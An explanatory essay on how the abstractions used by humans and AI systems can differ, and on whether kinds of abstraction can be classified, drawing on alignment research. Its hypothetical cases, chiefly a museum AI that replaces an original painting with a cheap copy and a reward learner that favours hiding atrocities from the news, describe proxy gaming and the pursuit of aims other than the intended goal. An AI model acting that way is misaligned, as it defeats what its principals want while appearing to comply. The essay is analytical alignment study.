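# Mismatched abstraction types between humans and AI systems, and whether abstraction types can be classified

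## What abstractions and abstraction types are

An abstraction is a summary that keeps some information about a thing and discards the rest. People think in abstractions nearly all the time and use them to state their goals, such as protecting a person, keeping a promise or respecting someone's property. An AI system that acts on a request has its own model of the world, which is also made of abstractions. If its abstractions differ from the speaker's, it may interpret the request in a way the speaker did not intend. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have mostly asked whether AI systems will learn the same abstractions as people. They have paid less attention to whether AI systems will use the same kinds of abstraction, and whether those kinds can be listed.

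John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher who works on the mathematics of abstraction, says in a 2022 AXRP podcast interview, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, that people care about things like trousers, windows and trees, and hardly at all about fluctuations in quantum fields. Describing human values precisely therefore requires a precise account of things like windows and trees. *Convergence of abstractions* points out that people largely share the abstractions "cat" and "pain" but disagree about whether a given colour is blue or green, and about what counts as freedom.

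### Discarding detail

A full description of a gas in a sealed box gives the position and velocity of every molecule. That is six numbers per molecule, and one mole of gas contains about 6 × 10²³ molecules. An engineer who wants to know how the gas will push on a piston can use its energy, its volume and the number of molecules, and ignore everything else.

The detail can be discarded because of chaos. Wentworth's example on AXRP is a table of billiard balls that bounce without losing energy. Each collision roughly doubles any error in a ball's direction, so after 27 collisions the error has grown more than a hundred-million-fold, and no realistic measurement of the starting positions helps to predict where the balls are now. But collisions only pass energy from ball to ball without changing the total, so a measurement of the total energy stays useful.

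A gear is a simpler case. It also contains an enormous number of atoms, but a mechanic who wants to predict the rest of the gearbox needs only the gear's angle of rotation. That angle is useful for a particular range of questions. It is a poor abstraction for predicting whether the gear is about to crack, which requires other information.

In mathematical terms an abstraction is a function. Let X stand for the complete state of the gas or the gear, and f(X) for the summary. Many different states X give the same f(X), which is what it means for f to discard detail. Wentworth's account of a good abstraction adds a condition. Let Y stand for anything far away from X, in the sense that many noisy intermediate steps separate the two. Then f is a good abstraction of X if

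P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)).

The left side is the probability of Y for someone who knows everything about X, and the right side is its probability for someone who knows only the summary. When the two are equal, the detail the summary leaves out doesn't affect any prediction about distant things. The function that keeps everything, f(X) = X, passes this test trivially, so the interesting cases are those where f(X) is much smaller than X. In practice the equality holds only approximately.

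Small summaries of this sort are not guaranteed to exist, but Wentworth argues in slides for the Topos Institute that they must exist fairly often, or science could not work as it does. An early physicist studying the speed of a sled could have worried about the phase of the moon and any number of other things, but a dozen or so variables turned out to be enough. There are also many bad abstractions. For example, philosophers sometimes discuss the composite object made up of one piece of Jupiter, one piece of Mars and one piece of somebody's hat. A mind could track that object but would gain almost nothing from it.

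### Concepts, ontologies and latent variables

A concept is one particular abstraction as a mind uses it, such as "tree" or "debt". This is close to the view that concepts are mental representations, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the default in cognitive science. However, Machery, a philosopher of psychology, finds "very little agreement about what concepts are" and concludes that psychologists should probably give up the notion. A minimal definition is enough for comparing human and artificial minds, because the comparison depends on which information a mind keeps and what it uses that information for.

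An ontology is the full set of concepts a mind uses to model the world. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* (2024), from XLab, a University of Chicago group that studies existential risk, lists some possible ontologies: atoms and empty space, classical or quantum physics, or medium-sized objects such as tables and people. A mind can have more than one ontology, as when a chemist thinks about molecules at work and soup at home.

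The same paper distinguishes two ways a mind can change. Someone who learns that a dog named Fido exists adds one item to an existing category, which XLab calls an ontic shift. Someone who comes to believe that dogs don't exist, or who radically revises what sort of thing they think a dog is, undergoes an ontological shift. Either can change behaviour a good deal, but only an ontological shift changes which concepts the person has.

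Researchers often describe concepts as latent variables, which are quantities that nobody observes directly but that an observer infers to explain what they do observe. The usual example is intelligence, which nobody can measure directly. Several imperfect measures of it tend to rise and fall together, and a single hidden quantity would explain why.

*Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* explains why this description also fits a ball, even though a ball is in plain view. A toddler receives a stream of light and touch, and the toddler's brain infers from it that there is one object over there. The general concept of a ball is a further step away from the senses. It amounts to a set of expectations that nobody has ever seen but that predict a great deal about the next ball: it will be roughly spherical, it will move through the air as a unit when thrown, and it will probably bounce or roll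 when it lands.

### New concepts and new types of concept

Wentworth gives the example of people who have spent their whole lives on an island near the equator and may have no concept of snow. If they went somewhere snowy, they would immediately recognise snow as a thing. They already group stuff by likeness, as with sand and rain, and snow is another group of that sort. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* makes the same point with visitors from another planet, who might arrive without any of our concepts but pick up some of them by looking around, if their senses gave them roughly the same data as ours.

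The islanders lacked a concept, but not an abstraction type. An abstraction type is a kind of abstraction, such as grouping by likeness, tracking one object through time, or summarising many effects by their common cause. Many concepts can share a type. For example, "snow", "sand" and "dog" all group things by likeness, whereas "Fido" refers to a single animal through changes of place, age and appearance, and would still apply to him if he came to look like some other dog.

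A mind that could only group things by likeness could still have an excellent concept of dogs. If it saw Fido on Monday and again on Friday, it would register two very similar dog sightings, but it could not represent that both were of the same animal. More sightings would sharpen its concept of dogs without enabling it to represent this. This is a mismatch of types, and the solution that worked for the islanders does not work here.

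Human examples tend to be ambiguous between the two. Traditional navigators in the Pacific sail from one island to another by imagining a third island and tracking its position against the stars during the voyage. Some Western anthropologists mistook the third island for an emergency refuge, though in some cases it does not exist. The navigators, in turn, had great difficulty with maps drawn from above. One could describe this as two unfamiliar concepts or as two types of spatial abstraction. Either way, scholars eventually worked out what the third island was for, so people were able to overcome the difference.

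Wentworth expects the same to hold between people and AI systems. In an online discussion, Wentworth writes that even when an AI system uses concepts people do not know, they will still largely be the kinds of concept a human can use. The exception is a system running on very large hardware, which could handle by brute force abstractions that do not fit in a human brain.

The snow case gives this expectation only modest support, because everyone in it has a human brain. The exception also concerns size, and an abstraction can be too big for a person without being of a type that people lack. In another of Wentworth's examples, the range of DNA sequences found in trees is far too large for anyone to hold in mind, yet biologists can refer to it, study its properties and estimate parts of it. An abstraction of a type that people lacked would be harder to deal with, since they might have no way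 even to refer to it.

XLab is less confident than Wentworth that AI concepts will stay familiar, at least outside everyday life. It expects an advanced system's concepts of dogs or chairs to stay close to ours, since there may be no better way to pick out dogs than by the features people already use. It considers alien concepts very likely in fundamental physics and mathematics, where people have replaced their own concepts several times. It also expects many new concepts that serve a special purpose, as "pawn" does in chess. A piece of wood is a pawn because the players have agreed to treat it according to certain rules, and nobody would invent the concept without first having the game.

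But alien concepts in this sense may still be of familiar types. XLab compares the difficulty to that of a modern physicist explaining electronics to people in the year 500. Those people would have been baffled because they lacked several centuries of intermediate concepts, but their descendants, with much the same brains, learned the subject. So while the comparison is good evidence that translation can be slow and hard, it is only weak evidence that AI systems will use types of abstraction that people cannot.

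### How much convergence to expect

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that the structure of the physical world leads many different minds to converge on roughly the same abstractions, and that these are mostly the ones people use in everyday thought and language.

John Maxwell, in a comment on the proposal, argued that it combines two claims. The unique abstraction hypothesis is that there is one definitive abstraction for any given phenomenon, and that a capable mind will find it. The useful abstraction hypothesis is that there is a finite space of abstractions that work well, and that different minds may settle on different ones. Maxwell accepts only the second. Languages, cultures and rival schools within one science divide up the same subject in different ways, although the people involved have nearly identical brains. Some ancient cultures had no concept of zero, and people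 today may similarly lack a concept that a future AI system will take for granted. Maxwell is still fairly optimistic. If the space is small enough, an AI system that learns a wide range of useful abstractions will probably learn ours too, and the remaining work is to identify which ones are ours.

In reply, Wentworth gives up part of the stronger claim, accepting that the abstractions a mind uses depend on what it has seen and what it cares about. But Wentworth still holds that the set of abstractions available is the same for every mind, and that they are distinct from one another. The analogy is a scatter of points that form six clumps. One clustering program may report six clusters, another may merge them into three columns and another into two rows, but no program finds a smooth range of answers in between. Likewise, a mind may or may not have the concept "tree", but no natural concept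 differs from "tree" by an arbitrarily small amount. Another commenter doubts this, arguing that small changes in a mind's values, senses or training should produce small changes in its concepts.

Neither of Maxwell's hypotheses is about types, and a mind could share all of our types even if most of its concepts differed from ours. The closest thing to a published claim about types is in *… Wait, our models of semantics should inform fluid mechanics?!?*, which proposes that all the concepts people use internally fall into a few types, and that language roughly marks these types as nouns, verbs, adjectives, and short phrases such as "dog fur". For example, a foreign word with no English equivalent is still a noun or a verb. The post adds that, on one version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, these few types form a complete typology. If so, AI systems may have many concepts that we lack,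 but those concepts would all belong to types we already use.

There is some reason to think that people, at least, work with a restricted set. On AXRP, Wentworth asks how a baby learns the word "apple". An image of a million bits can take 2 to the power of a million forms, and a rule for recognising apples has to classify each of them. A learner that treated every possible rule as equally likely would need about as many labelled pictures as there are possible images to settle on one. Babies need only one or two, so they must start with some notion of which groupings a word could mean. This is a convincing argument that a restriction exists, but the restriction might come from the world, as Wentworth thinks, or from the human brain. If it comes from the brain, an AI system could start with a different one.

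### A term without an agreed definition

"Abstraction type" has no agreed definition. Parts of speech are too coarse, because "Fido", "dog", "debt" and "chair" are all nouns. The post *A Test Suite for Concepts* covers only nouns, but its provisional list is still varied: categories and individuals, rigid objects, an enclosed gas, beings with some agency, and very abstract matters such as monogamy. A reader's comment on the post proposes adding "chair". Rocking chairs, stools and airplane seats have little in common physically, but one person can sit on any of them, and this seems to be a different unifying principle from the one that unites dogs. The post warns against building a full typology now, because the structure of the environment should determine the types. *Are There Kinds of Concepts?* (Medin, Lynch and Solomon, 2000) reviews taxonomies that psychologists have proposed.

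The mathematics doesn't supply a list of types either. The condition on f given earlier suits gases and gears, but Wentworth conceded in 2022 that the framework behind it did not handle mathematical abstractions at all. His example was the algebraic concept of a group, which is plainly a natural abstraction but has no location, so nothing can be far away from it. He expected the framework to extend to such cases eventually. Without that extension, the formal definition covers only some of the apparent types.

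A careless definition of "abstraction type" can settle in advance whether minds share the same types. If every function that discards detail belongs to one type, all minds trivially share it. At the other extreme, where every concept is its own type, the islanders' ignorance of snow was already a mismatch of types. A useful definition has to fall between these extremes and explain why experience alone was enough for the islanders to learn "snow" but would not be enough for a mind that only groups by likeness to learn "Fido".

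Two questions remain. Can a mismatch of types, rather than an ordinary gap in concepts, cause an AI system to pursue a different goal from the one it was given? And can the types be classified, so that people could tell whether a system uses a type they lack?

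## How a goal stated in one set of abstractions is misread in another

A goal can change meaning when humans and an AI system use different types of abstractions, even if the system pursues the goal as faithfully as its abstractions allow. No single author describes the whole mechanism, so the account below is a reconstruction from work on reward functions, ontologies and human values.

### Why abstractions differ

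Two people who say "apple" may picture different apples, one red and sweet, the other green and tart, and still understand each other. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to people's similar bodies, senses and social lives. An AI system shares much less of this background.

An AI system's sensors limit what it can distinguish. A camera gives the same picture of two closed boxes that differ only in what they contain. A system that keeps no record of earlier inputs can group things by likeness but cannot follow one object through time. Training data can also lead a system to the wrong feature. Rane and colleagues mention an image classifier that learned to attach the word "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf photographs.

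The fourth source of difference is the training objective. Kaj Sotala, in a 2015 series of posts on concepts and AI safety, describes concepts as tools for obtaining reward. Suppose an action earns a reward in one situation, and four other situations each lead there in a single step. A learner benefits from treating those four alike, so it forms a concept that covers them. Sotala illustrates this with a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games. In *Space Invaders*, the program's internal representations of two screens tended to be close together if it predicted similar future reward from them, even when the screens looked different. If Sotala is right, a system with different rewards from ours will group together some things that we distinguish.

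Sotala adds that people also build models of their surroundings without seeking any particular reward, partly out of curiosity. The account is an imperfect fit for language models too, since they are trained mostly to predict text. But prediction is still an objective, and it makes only some distinctions worth keeping.

### When a goal is expressible

Let s stand for a complete history of the world, and u(s) for how good that history is according to the goal. Let φ(s) be everything that the AI system's abstractions keep about s. The goal is expressible in φ if

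whenever φ(s) = φ(s′), u(s) = u(s′).

In words, any two histories that the system's abstractions fail to distinguish must be equally good. When this holds, we can restate the goal in the system's own terms by giving each summary the value that all the histories behind it share. This yields a rule v with u(s) = v(φ(s)) for every s. If the condition fails for even one pair of histories, no such rule exists, because v would have to give one summary two different values.

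In a hypothetical case, a museum asks an AI system to keep an original painting. The value u of a history is 1 if the museum still has the original and 0 if someone has replaced it with a perfect copy. The system's abstractions, φ, describe only the present moment. In both histories, s and s′, an identical-looking canvas now hangs on the same wall, so φ(s) = φ(s′) even though u(s) ≠ u(s′). The system's abstractions therefore cannot express the goal.

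The system could still be excellent at prediction. If the copy is perfect, nothing that later happens to the canvas depends on whether it is the original. A summary of the present can therefore omit that fact and still meet Wentworth's condition for a good abstraction, which is that the discarded detail makes no difference to predictions about distant things. The museum cares about a difference that has no further physical effects, and training a system only to predict would do little to make it track that difference.

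Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward, has proven cases of the same failure. The standard kind of reward function is Markov, meaning that the reward at each step depends only on the current state and action. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proved that some tasks cannot be expressed with such a function. One example is a grid where the agent should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. The state gives only the agent's position, so the reward cannot depend on which way the agent moved before.

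Abel and colleagues also drew random tasks in very small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and found some inexpressible tasks in nearly every setting they tried. This suggests that the problem is not limited to contrived examples. It also extends beyond goals about the past. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) studies tasks that combine several objectives, risk-sensitive tasks, and modal tasks, which concern what could happen as well as what does.

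Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023) note in *Goal Alignment* that planning researchers can turn a constraint on a whole course of events into a fact about its final state. The museum could make its goal expressible this way by adding an entry to the system's description of the present that permanently reads "replaced" after a swap. But this entry summarizes history, and someone who already has that type of abstraction must define the entry and keep it accurate.

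### How a stand-in replaces the goal

When a goal is inexpressible, training still finds the rule v that best fits the training examples, and this rule stands in for the goal. If training penalises squared errors, the best v gives each summary the average value of all the training histories that share it.

Suppose that 99% of the paintings in the museum's training cases were originals. The system then gives a score of 0.99 to any history that ends with either the original or a copy on the wall. This looks like a good fit, since the score is off by only 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100. Now suppose that looking after the original subtracts 0.05 from the score, while making a copy and disposing of the original subtracts 0.01.

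| Action | Cost | System's score after cost | True value after cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Replace it with a copy | 0.01 | 0.98 | −0.01 |

The system chooses the copy, and the museum ends up 0.96 worse off than it could have been. More data of the same kind would not help. Changing the share of originals in training shifts both scores equally, so the copy always scores 0.04 higher. Even if every training case were an original and the training error fell to zero, the system would still make the copy.

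The stand-in and the goal hardly ever disagreed in training, because people seldom swap paintings for perfect copies. But once the system starts to optimise, it looks for the easiest way to get a high score. If the goal requires something hard that the stand-in doesn't measure, the system can save effort by leaving it out. Optimisation therefore produces the kinds of disagreement that were rare in the training data.

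Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) study this effect in general in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They prove that a sufficiently low expected error in the learned reward guarantees low regret, which is how far a system's behaviour falls short of the best available. However, for any fixed level of error, there are realistic training distributions under which regret can still be high, mainly because optimisation moves the system away from the situations it was trained on.

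The reassuring half of this result does not help the museum. If 1% of the cases are copies, any rule about the present moment has a mean squared error of at least 0.0099, however much data there is. Without copies in the data, the error can fall to zero, but it then does not show how the system will treat copies.

AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview with a researcher who works on extending goals to new situations, describes a related failure. An AI system earns reward for producing images of happy people. In training, every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it and every unsmiling face has the word "sad". Later the system gains the ability to change the text, so it can produce unsmiling faces labelled "happy". Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for cases like this, where the features used to define a goal break down or stop occurring together.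 His group has worked on having the system detect the split and generate several candidate readings of the goal. That is promising for the smiling faces because the system can represent both the expression and the text, whereas the museum's system has no second feature to use.

### Finer detail or another type

Some misreadings involve no mismatch of types. If the system describes rooms so coarsely that oil paintings and printed posters both count as "picture", it might replace the painting with a poster. This also fails the expressibility condition, but a better camera can fix it, because brushstrokes are visible in the present and the system only has to split one category into two.

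If a copy of a painting is perfect, a better camera will describe both canvases in more detail, but the descriptions will still match. To tell the canvases apart, the system needs an abstraction over histories, one that connects today's canvas with the canvas that hung there last year. Pigments are a better stand-in for that history than appearance is, because real copies are never quite perfect and a laboratory may be able to identify a forgery from its pigments. But a system that checks pigments would still accept a copy made with the right ones.

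Children provide a human case that looks more like the poster. A young child often thinks that a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into each. Rane and colleagues point out that the child and an adult may therefore disagree about how to share juice fairly. The child can see how wide the glass is but lacks the concept of volume, which children acquire as they grow up.

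Examples alone may not reveal which type of abstraction a speaker has in mind. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears someone say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit. The word might mean a rabbit, a momentary stage in a rabbit's life, or an attached part of a rabbit. Quine argued that all of these fit any evidence the linguist could collect from the speaker's behaviour. A rabbit and a rabbit stage differ in type, because only the rabbit lasts through time. A museum that teaches its system by pointing at paintings gives it the same ambiguous evidence.

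The linguist, like the baby learning "apple", finds some guesses more natural than others and would probably try "rabbit" first. An AI system might start with a different guess, and the examples would not show that the guess was wrong.

### Moving a goal into a new ontology

The problem can also arise inside a single mind that changes its ontology. Sotala's example is the law of land ownership after the invention of the aeroplane. Owners had a right to keep people off their land, but the old concept did not settle how far up the right extended. Courts and legislators eventually limited it to a certain height. Sotala guesses that they asked which version best served what people already valued, since a plane high overhead does the owner no harm and flying would be unworkable if pilots needed permission from everyone below.

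Suppose a system's goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the system adopts a quantum ontology in which atoms are no longer basic objects, or do not appear at all, its goal may have no clear meaning. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, De Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis and tries to find a systematic procedure for handling such cases.

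The proposed procedure applies to small models with a finite number of hidden states. Each model specifies how every action moves the system between states and what its sensors report in each state. A map m assigns each state of the new model a probability distribution over the states of the old one, and a second map n goes in the other direction. The utility of a new state is the average utility of the old states, weighted by the probabilities m assigns to them.

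De Blanc looks for maps that let each model simulate the other. If m translates a state from the new model into the old one, the old model is used to predict an action's effect, and n translates the result back, the answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in reverse, and the two models should predict similar sensor readings. A computer program adjusts m and n to minimize the total mismatch, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions.

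De Blanc tried this on a system whose goal is to stand at the right end of a corridor. The system's model of the corridor starts with four locations and is then corrected to five. The program matched the left end with the left end and the right end with the right end, and divided the new middle location about equally between the two old inner ones. The translated goal was still to stand at the right end.

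This case was easy because the goal concerned a location that is easy to identify in both models. If the goal had been to stand in the second location from the left, the same map would have given the new middle location a utility of about 0.5, which is hard to justify, as any other value would be.

De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. The program found several local optima, and the published map is the best of ten runs. A different measure of mismatch, or different weights for its components, could produce a different map. More fundamentally, the criterion takes no account of the goal. It preserves the distinctions that matter for simulating the models, which may not be the ones that matter to the person who set the goal.

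The painting can serve as an illustration again. Let the old model have two states, "original" and "copy", which look identical, and two actions, leaving the painting alone and replacing it. The new model has just one state, "painting on the wall". Let q be the probability with which m translates this state as "original". In the old model there are four combinations of state and action, of which one ends with the original and three end with a copy. The total mismatch is therefore

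−ln q − 3 ln(1 − q),

which is smallest when q = 1/4. So the painting on the wall gets a utility of 0.25 whether or not the system has replaced it, and the cheaper copy wins again.

The figure of 0.25 does not reflect what the museum wants. A third action that also left the painting alone would raise it to 1/3. The mismatch is still useful as a warning, because its smallest achievable value is about 2.25, while a perfect match would give zero. A cautious designer could have the system stop and ask for help whenever the mismatch stays high.

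### The pointers problem

De Blanc considers one mind before and after its ontology changes, whereas Wentworth's 2020 post *The Pointers Problem* considers a person with values and an AI system trying to satisfy them. Wentworth starts from the observation that people's values depend mostly on latent variables in their own models of the world, such as whether other people are happy.

People care about the true values of the variables in their goals, not just their estimates of them. Wentworth imagines an AI system that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In one world a genocide is happening in an obscure country, but nothing in the pictures draws attention to it, so the person ranks that world no lower than the others. If the news photographs from some worlds do show mass graves, and the person ranks those worlds low, the system may learn to favour worlds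 in which genocides stay out of the news.

More pictures would not necessarily solve this. *The Pointers Problem* argues that the difficulty lies in the kind of data as well as the amount, since values can depend on hidden differences between things that look the same, such as a sincere smile and an insincere one. Similarly, whether the painting is the original is a latent variable in the museum's model, and photographs of the wall do not determine whether it is.

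The pointers problem is the problem of specifying which variables in the world, or in another mind's model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means. Without an answer, an AI system must use either the person's model of the world, which may predict badly, or its own, in which the things the person values may not be defined.

Wanting ghosts to be happy is an extreme example, because "ghost" probably refers to nothing in the world. Wentworth thinks that many other concepts, such as "tree", do refer to patterns that an AI system with a radically different model could still discover.

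The ghost and the painting need different responses. If there are no ghosts, a better model of the world will not reveal what the person's wish requires, so someone has to decide what, if anything, should replace it. In the painting case, there is a fact about whether the museum still has the original, and the system only lacks the abstraction needed to represent it. The stronger claim that some human concepts have no translation at all into an AI system's ontology needs a separate argument.

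### Options that the goal does not anticipate

So far the AI system's abstractions have been too coarse for the goal. Problems can also arise when the goal's abstractions are too coarse for the AI system. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon and Oxford, argues that a superintelligent AI would have options that people could not have imagined and that our concepts fit badly. Nobody can give a direct example of an option that humans cannot conceive, so Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* uses an analogy in which ants have somehow got humans to serve them. The humans must do what the ants would want by the ants' own concepts, and seven short fictional memoirs describe how this might go.

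In the first memoir, humans build bridges for the ants and kill anteaters, because ants understand both. When a disease kills many ants, the humans do not know what to do, because they never developed any science. In the second memoir, the humans have more freedom and are rewarded for killing anteaters. They set up enormous anteater farms and release anteaters next to ant colonies so that they can kill the anteaters for the reward. The ants could not have ruled this out in advance, because they cannot understand what an anteater farm is.

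In the remaining memoirs, humans act under various restrictions. Humans who may take only actions that ants can recognise can lead infected ants away from the colony but may not develop an antifungal drug. Humans who may do anything except alter an ant hill fill other planets with laboratories devoted to protecting the ants on Earth. In the last memoir, a council tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood physics, and decides to send some of them away at close to the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, because ants that understood physics would be very different creatures.

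This difficulty is distinct from the expressibility condition. Humans can easily represent everything that ants distinguish, so they could write down the ants' goal without loss. But the goal, as ants would state it, gives no basis for choosing between options that ants cannot tell apart. Similarly, if courts had to apply a medieval charter to gene editing, its words would keep their original meaning but would not settle most of the important questions.

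The analogy may exaggerate how badly off people would be, since people, unlike ants, can use language to ask questions and science to extend their concepts. Conitzer considers whether people could learn to understand everything significant with enough effort and help, and finds it fairly plausible that we have much left to learn. But Conitzer sees no reason to be confident that we could understand everything important, and suggests that quantum physics may already be near our limits. The memoirs are thought experiments about whether certain forms of control would be desirable if they worked, not evidence that AI systems will ever be to us as we are to ants.

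### Experiments on misread goals

*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) reproduces this misreading on a small scale in simulations of inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer watches someone's behaviour and infers the rewards that would explain it. The paper argues that the standard method fails when the observer and the person use different concepts. For example, someone may stand in a bike lane without knowing what a bike lane is. An observer who overlooks this possibility might conclude that the person wants to be hit by a bicycle.

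The standard method assumes that the person plans with a correct model T of what each action leads to. Rane and colleagues instead infer the person's reward R together with the simplified model T̃ that the person may be using. If ζ is the observed path, they calculate

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) P(R, T̃).

They also give an upper limit on how much performance an observer can lose by ignoring T̃:

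γ|R|max / (1 − γ)² × max‖T − T̃‖₁.

Here γ is the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count, |R|max is the size of the largest reward, and the last factor is the largest difference between the two models' predictions. With γ = 0.9, the limit is 90 times the largest reward for each unit of difference, so a modest conceptual error could in principle greatly reduce the total reward. But with that γ, the total discounted rewards from any two ways of behaving can differ by at most 20 times the largest reward. For large differences between T and T̃, the formula therefore adds no information beyond this maximum, and the simulations are more informative.

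The simulations used three mazes, each with a pink goal, a yellow goal and some blue blocks. Most squares in the blocks were solid, but a few lighter squares, called notches, allowed passage. Some walkers understood notches, while others treated every block as solid. In two of the mazes, the pink goal could be reached only through a notch. A walker who preferred pink but did not understand notches therefore went to yellow in those two mazes and to pink in the third.

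The standard method confidently reached the wrong conclusion that this walker preferred yellow. The method that also inferred the walker's model identified the preference correctly. When the walkers did understand notches, the two methods performed equally well.

Rane, Ho and colleagues (2024) then showed the same paths to 100 people. In the peer-reviewed version of the paper, they report that 70% correctly identified the preference of the walker who wanted pink but did not understand notches. In the other three scenarios, 98% or 99% were correct. People's answers correlated at 0.970 with the joint method's and at 0.757 with the standard method's. These correlations rest on only four scenarios, so the 70% is more convincing evidence that people take account of what others know. The other 30% made the same mistake as the standard method.

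The experiment shows that a conceptual mismatch can reverse an inferred preference, but only for a mismatch within one type. A notch is a visible feature of the present maze, and the researchers had built into the joint method the possibility that walkers might not notice it. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that such a hand-coded model would not be enough in real settings, where a person might overlook countless features. A mismatch of types would be even harder to handle, because the right alternative might not be among the models the observer considers.

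Mechergui and Sreedharan study a case in which the mistaken beliefs are about the AI system itself. Someone asks a household robot for tea and suggests that it climb a ladder to fetch the good tea leaves, not realising that it can't climb ladders. The robot could satisfy the request as stated by using the poor leaves at the bottom of the cupboard. Instead, it works out what the plan would have achieved if the person's beliefs had been correct, and asks questions to find out which parts of that outcome matter. The person presumably cares about the leaves and not the ladder. This is a sensible way to recover a goal from mistaken instructions, but it assumes that the robot and the person describe the world with the same basic facts, an assumption the museum's system does not meet.

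### Understanding a goal without adopting it

An AI system may also understand the goal and still do the wrong thing. It could have the concept of an original painting, know that the museum wants to keep its original, and make the copy anyway because training gave it some other aim. Its behaviour would look the same as that of a system that cannot tell the original's history from the copy's.

One way to separate the two failures is to test whether the system can make the distinction, by describing a swap to it and asking whether the museum still has the original. A system whose abstractions cover only the present could only guess. Today's language models answer such questions easily, which is good evidence that they can represent histories in some form.

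However, a right answer doesn't show that the system's goal uses the same abstraction. A system could contain a good model of human judgement and still choose its actions with a separate score that covers only the present moment. It would then explain correctly why the copy is worthless to the museum, and make the copy anyway. Giving this system more types of abstraction wouldn't help, because it already has the one it needs. Its designers would have to change what the score depends on. A system that answers the question wrongly needs the missing type first, because no score based on its existing abstractions can express the goal.

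## The pessimistic case for needing a universal set of types

To supply a type of abstraction that an AI system lacks, its designers need to know which types the system has and how these relate to ours. A pessimist could argue that nobody can promise to do this for every future system without a universal set of abstraction types, meaning a set of types into which people could translate, at bearable cost, any abstraction that a capable mind might use. The argument has four premises:

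1. People state their goals in human types of abstraction.
2. A capable AI system may use types of abstraction that people lack.
3. A goal carries over safely only if each part of it has a faithful translation into the system's abstractions.
4. Nobody can know beforehand which types a system will use.

Therefore, guaranteeing that goals carry over safely would require a set of types that covers every possible case. Designers could then describe the goal and the system's abstractions in the same terms and check whether the system can express the goal.

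This argument is a reconstruction, and its sources do not discuss abstraction types under that name. The closest in spirit is *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. It looks for a way to train AI systems that works however large they become and whatever they learn, because a strategy that works for human-level AI might fail soon afterwards and leave too little time to find another. The report therefore rejects any proposal that fails in even one case, however unlikely. However, it is looking for a general method of finding translations, which could provide the guarantee without anyone having to list the types first. The argument's conclusion is therefore slightly too strong even if all four premises are true.

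### Which concepts would differ most

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons for expecting this, he writes that an AI "doesn't have thoughts built up from the same concepts you use". He thinks very little inside GPT-3, a language model from 2020, would translate into comprehensible human thought even if we could read it. His claim is about concepts in general, and he asserts it more than he argues for it. He calls the list a set of rants that he isn't particularly happy with.

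He gave a more graded view two years later, in a comment on Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), a post about their disagreements. Yudkowsky expects some agreement between human and AI ontologies when the aim is only to predict the natural world, and would not be surprised if an AI system had distinct thoughts about electrons. He expects less agreement on concepts related to possible actions, and the least on reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind's own internals.

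Yudkowsky's example is "easy to understand". People call an argument easy if it takes them little effort, but an AI system may have nothing that corresponds to effort. It might instead sort problems by how well each of seven methods works on them. Yudkowsky allows that "easy to understand" may be general enough to have a counterpart anyway. But he also considers human values heavily reflective, as well as corrigibility, which roughly means a willingness to accept correction and shutdown. Another participant in the discussion points out that many of our values concern our own experiences, such as happiness and pain, and that people also want some control over their own futures. By contrast, a robot that only wants there to be less blue in the world hardly needs reflective concepts.

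We can write a reflective concept as a function of a thing and a mind. Let e(x, m) be the effort that a mind m needs to understand x. When people call something easy, they mean that e(x, person) is small. If an AI system has no such thing as effort, e(x, AI) is undefined, but e(x, person) is still a fact about people that the system could learn. Two commenters on Wentworth's post make much the same point. One says that we can restate a reflective concept as facts about the speaker, and the other says that we could learn what an alien species finds easy without consulting our own sense of ease.

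So reflective concepts may well be translatable, but the translation has to include a description of the relevant human internals, which nobody can currently write. Yudkowsky's reply is therefore better evidence that some translations will be long than that AI systems will use types we lack.

The philosophers Cappelen and Dever, in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, describe something closer to a missing type. They first imagine a community where people are dying younger and nobody knows why. An AI system searches medical records, weather data, traffic records and other data, and finds a factor common to some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system. No human concept covers this factor, but the system is at least sorting things into a category, so people might learn the category from examples or find a similar one of their own.

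The second case is an AI system that draws maps and is free to improve its own methods. Over time, its symbols stop standing for individual things, and its layouts mix spatial, temporal and political relations. Eventually, people might not recognise the output as a map. They would then lack a type as well as a concept, and examples may not help because people wouldn't know what they were examples of.

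Christiano and colleagues worry most about mismatches of this sort, which are so messy that people might not recognise the system's abstractions. They note that researchers who look inside large language models recognise some of the structures and computations but not many others. This is weak evidence for missing types, since the unrecognised ones could be familiar types that nobody has decoded yet. AI systems may still use types we lack, but these sources do not show how likely that is.

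### Translations that exist but are too long

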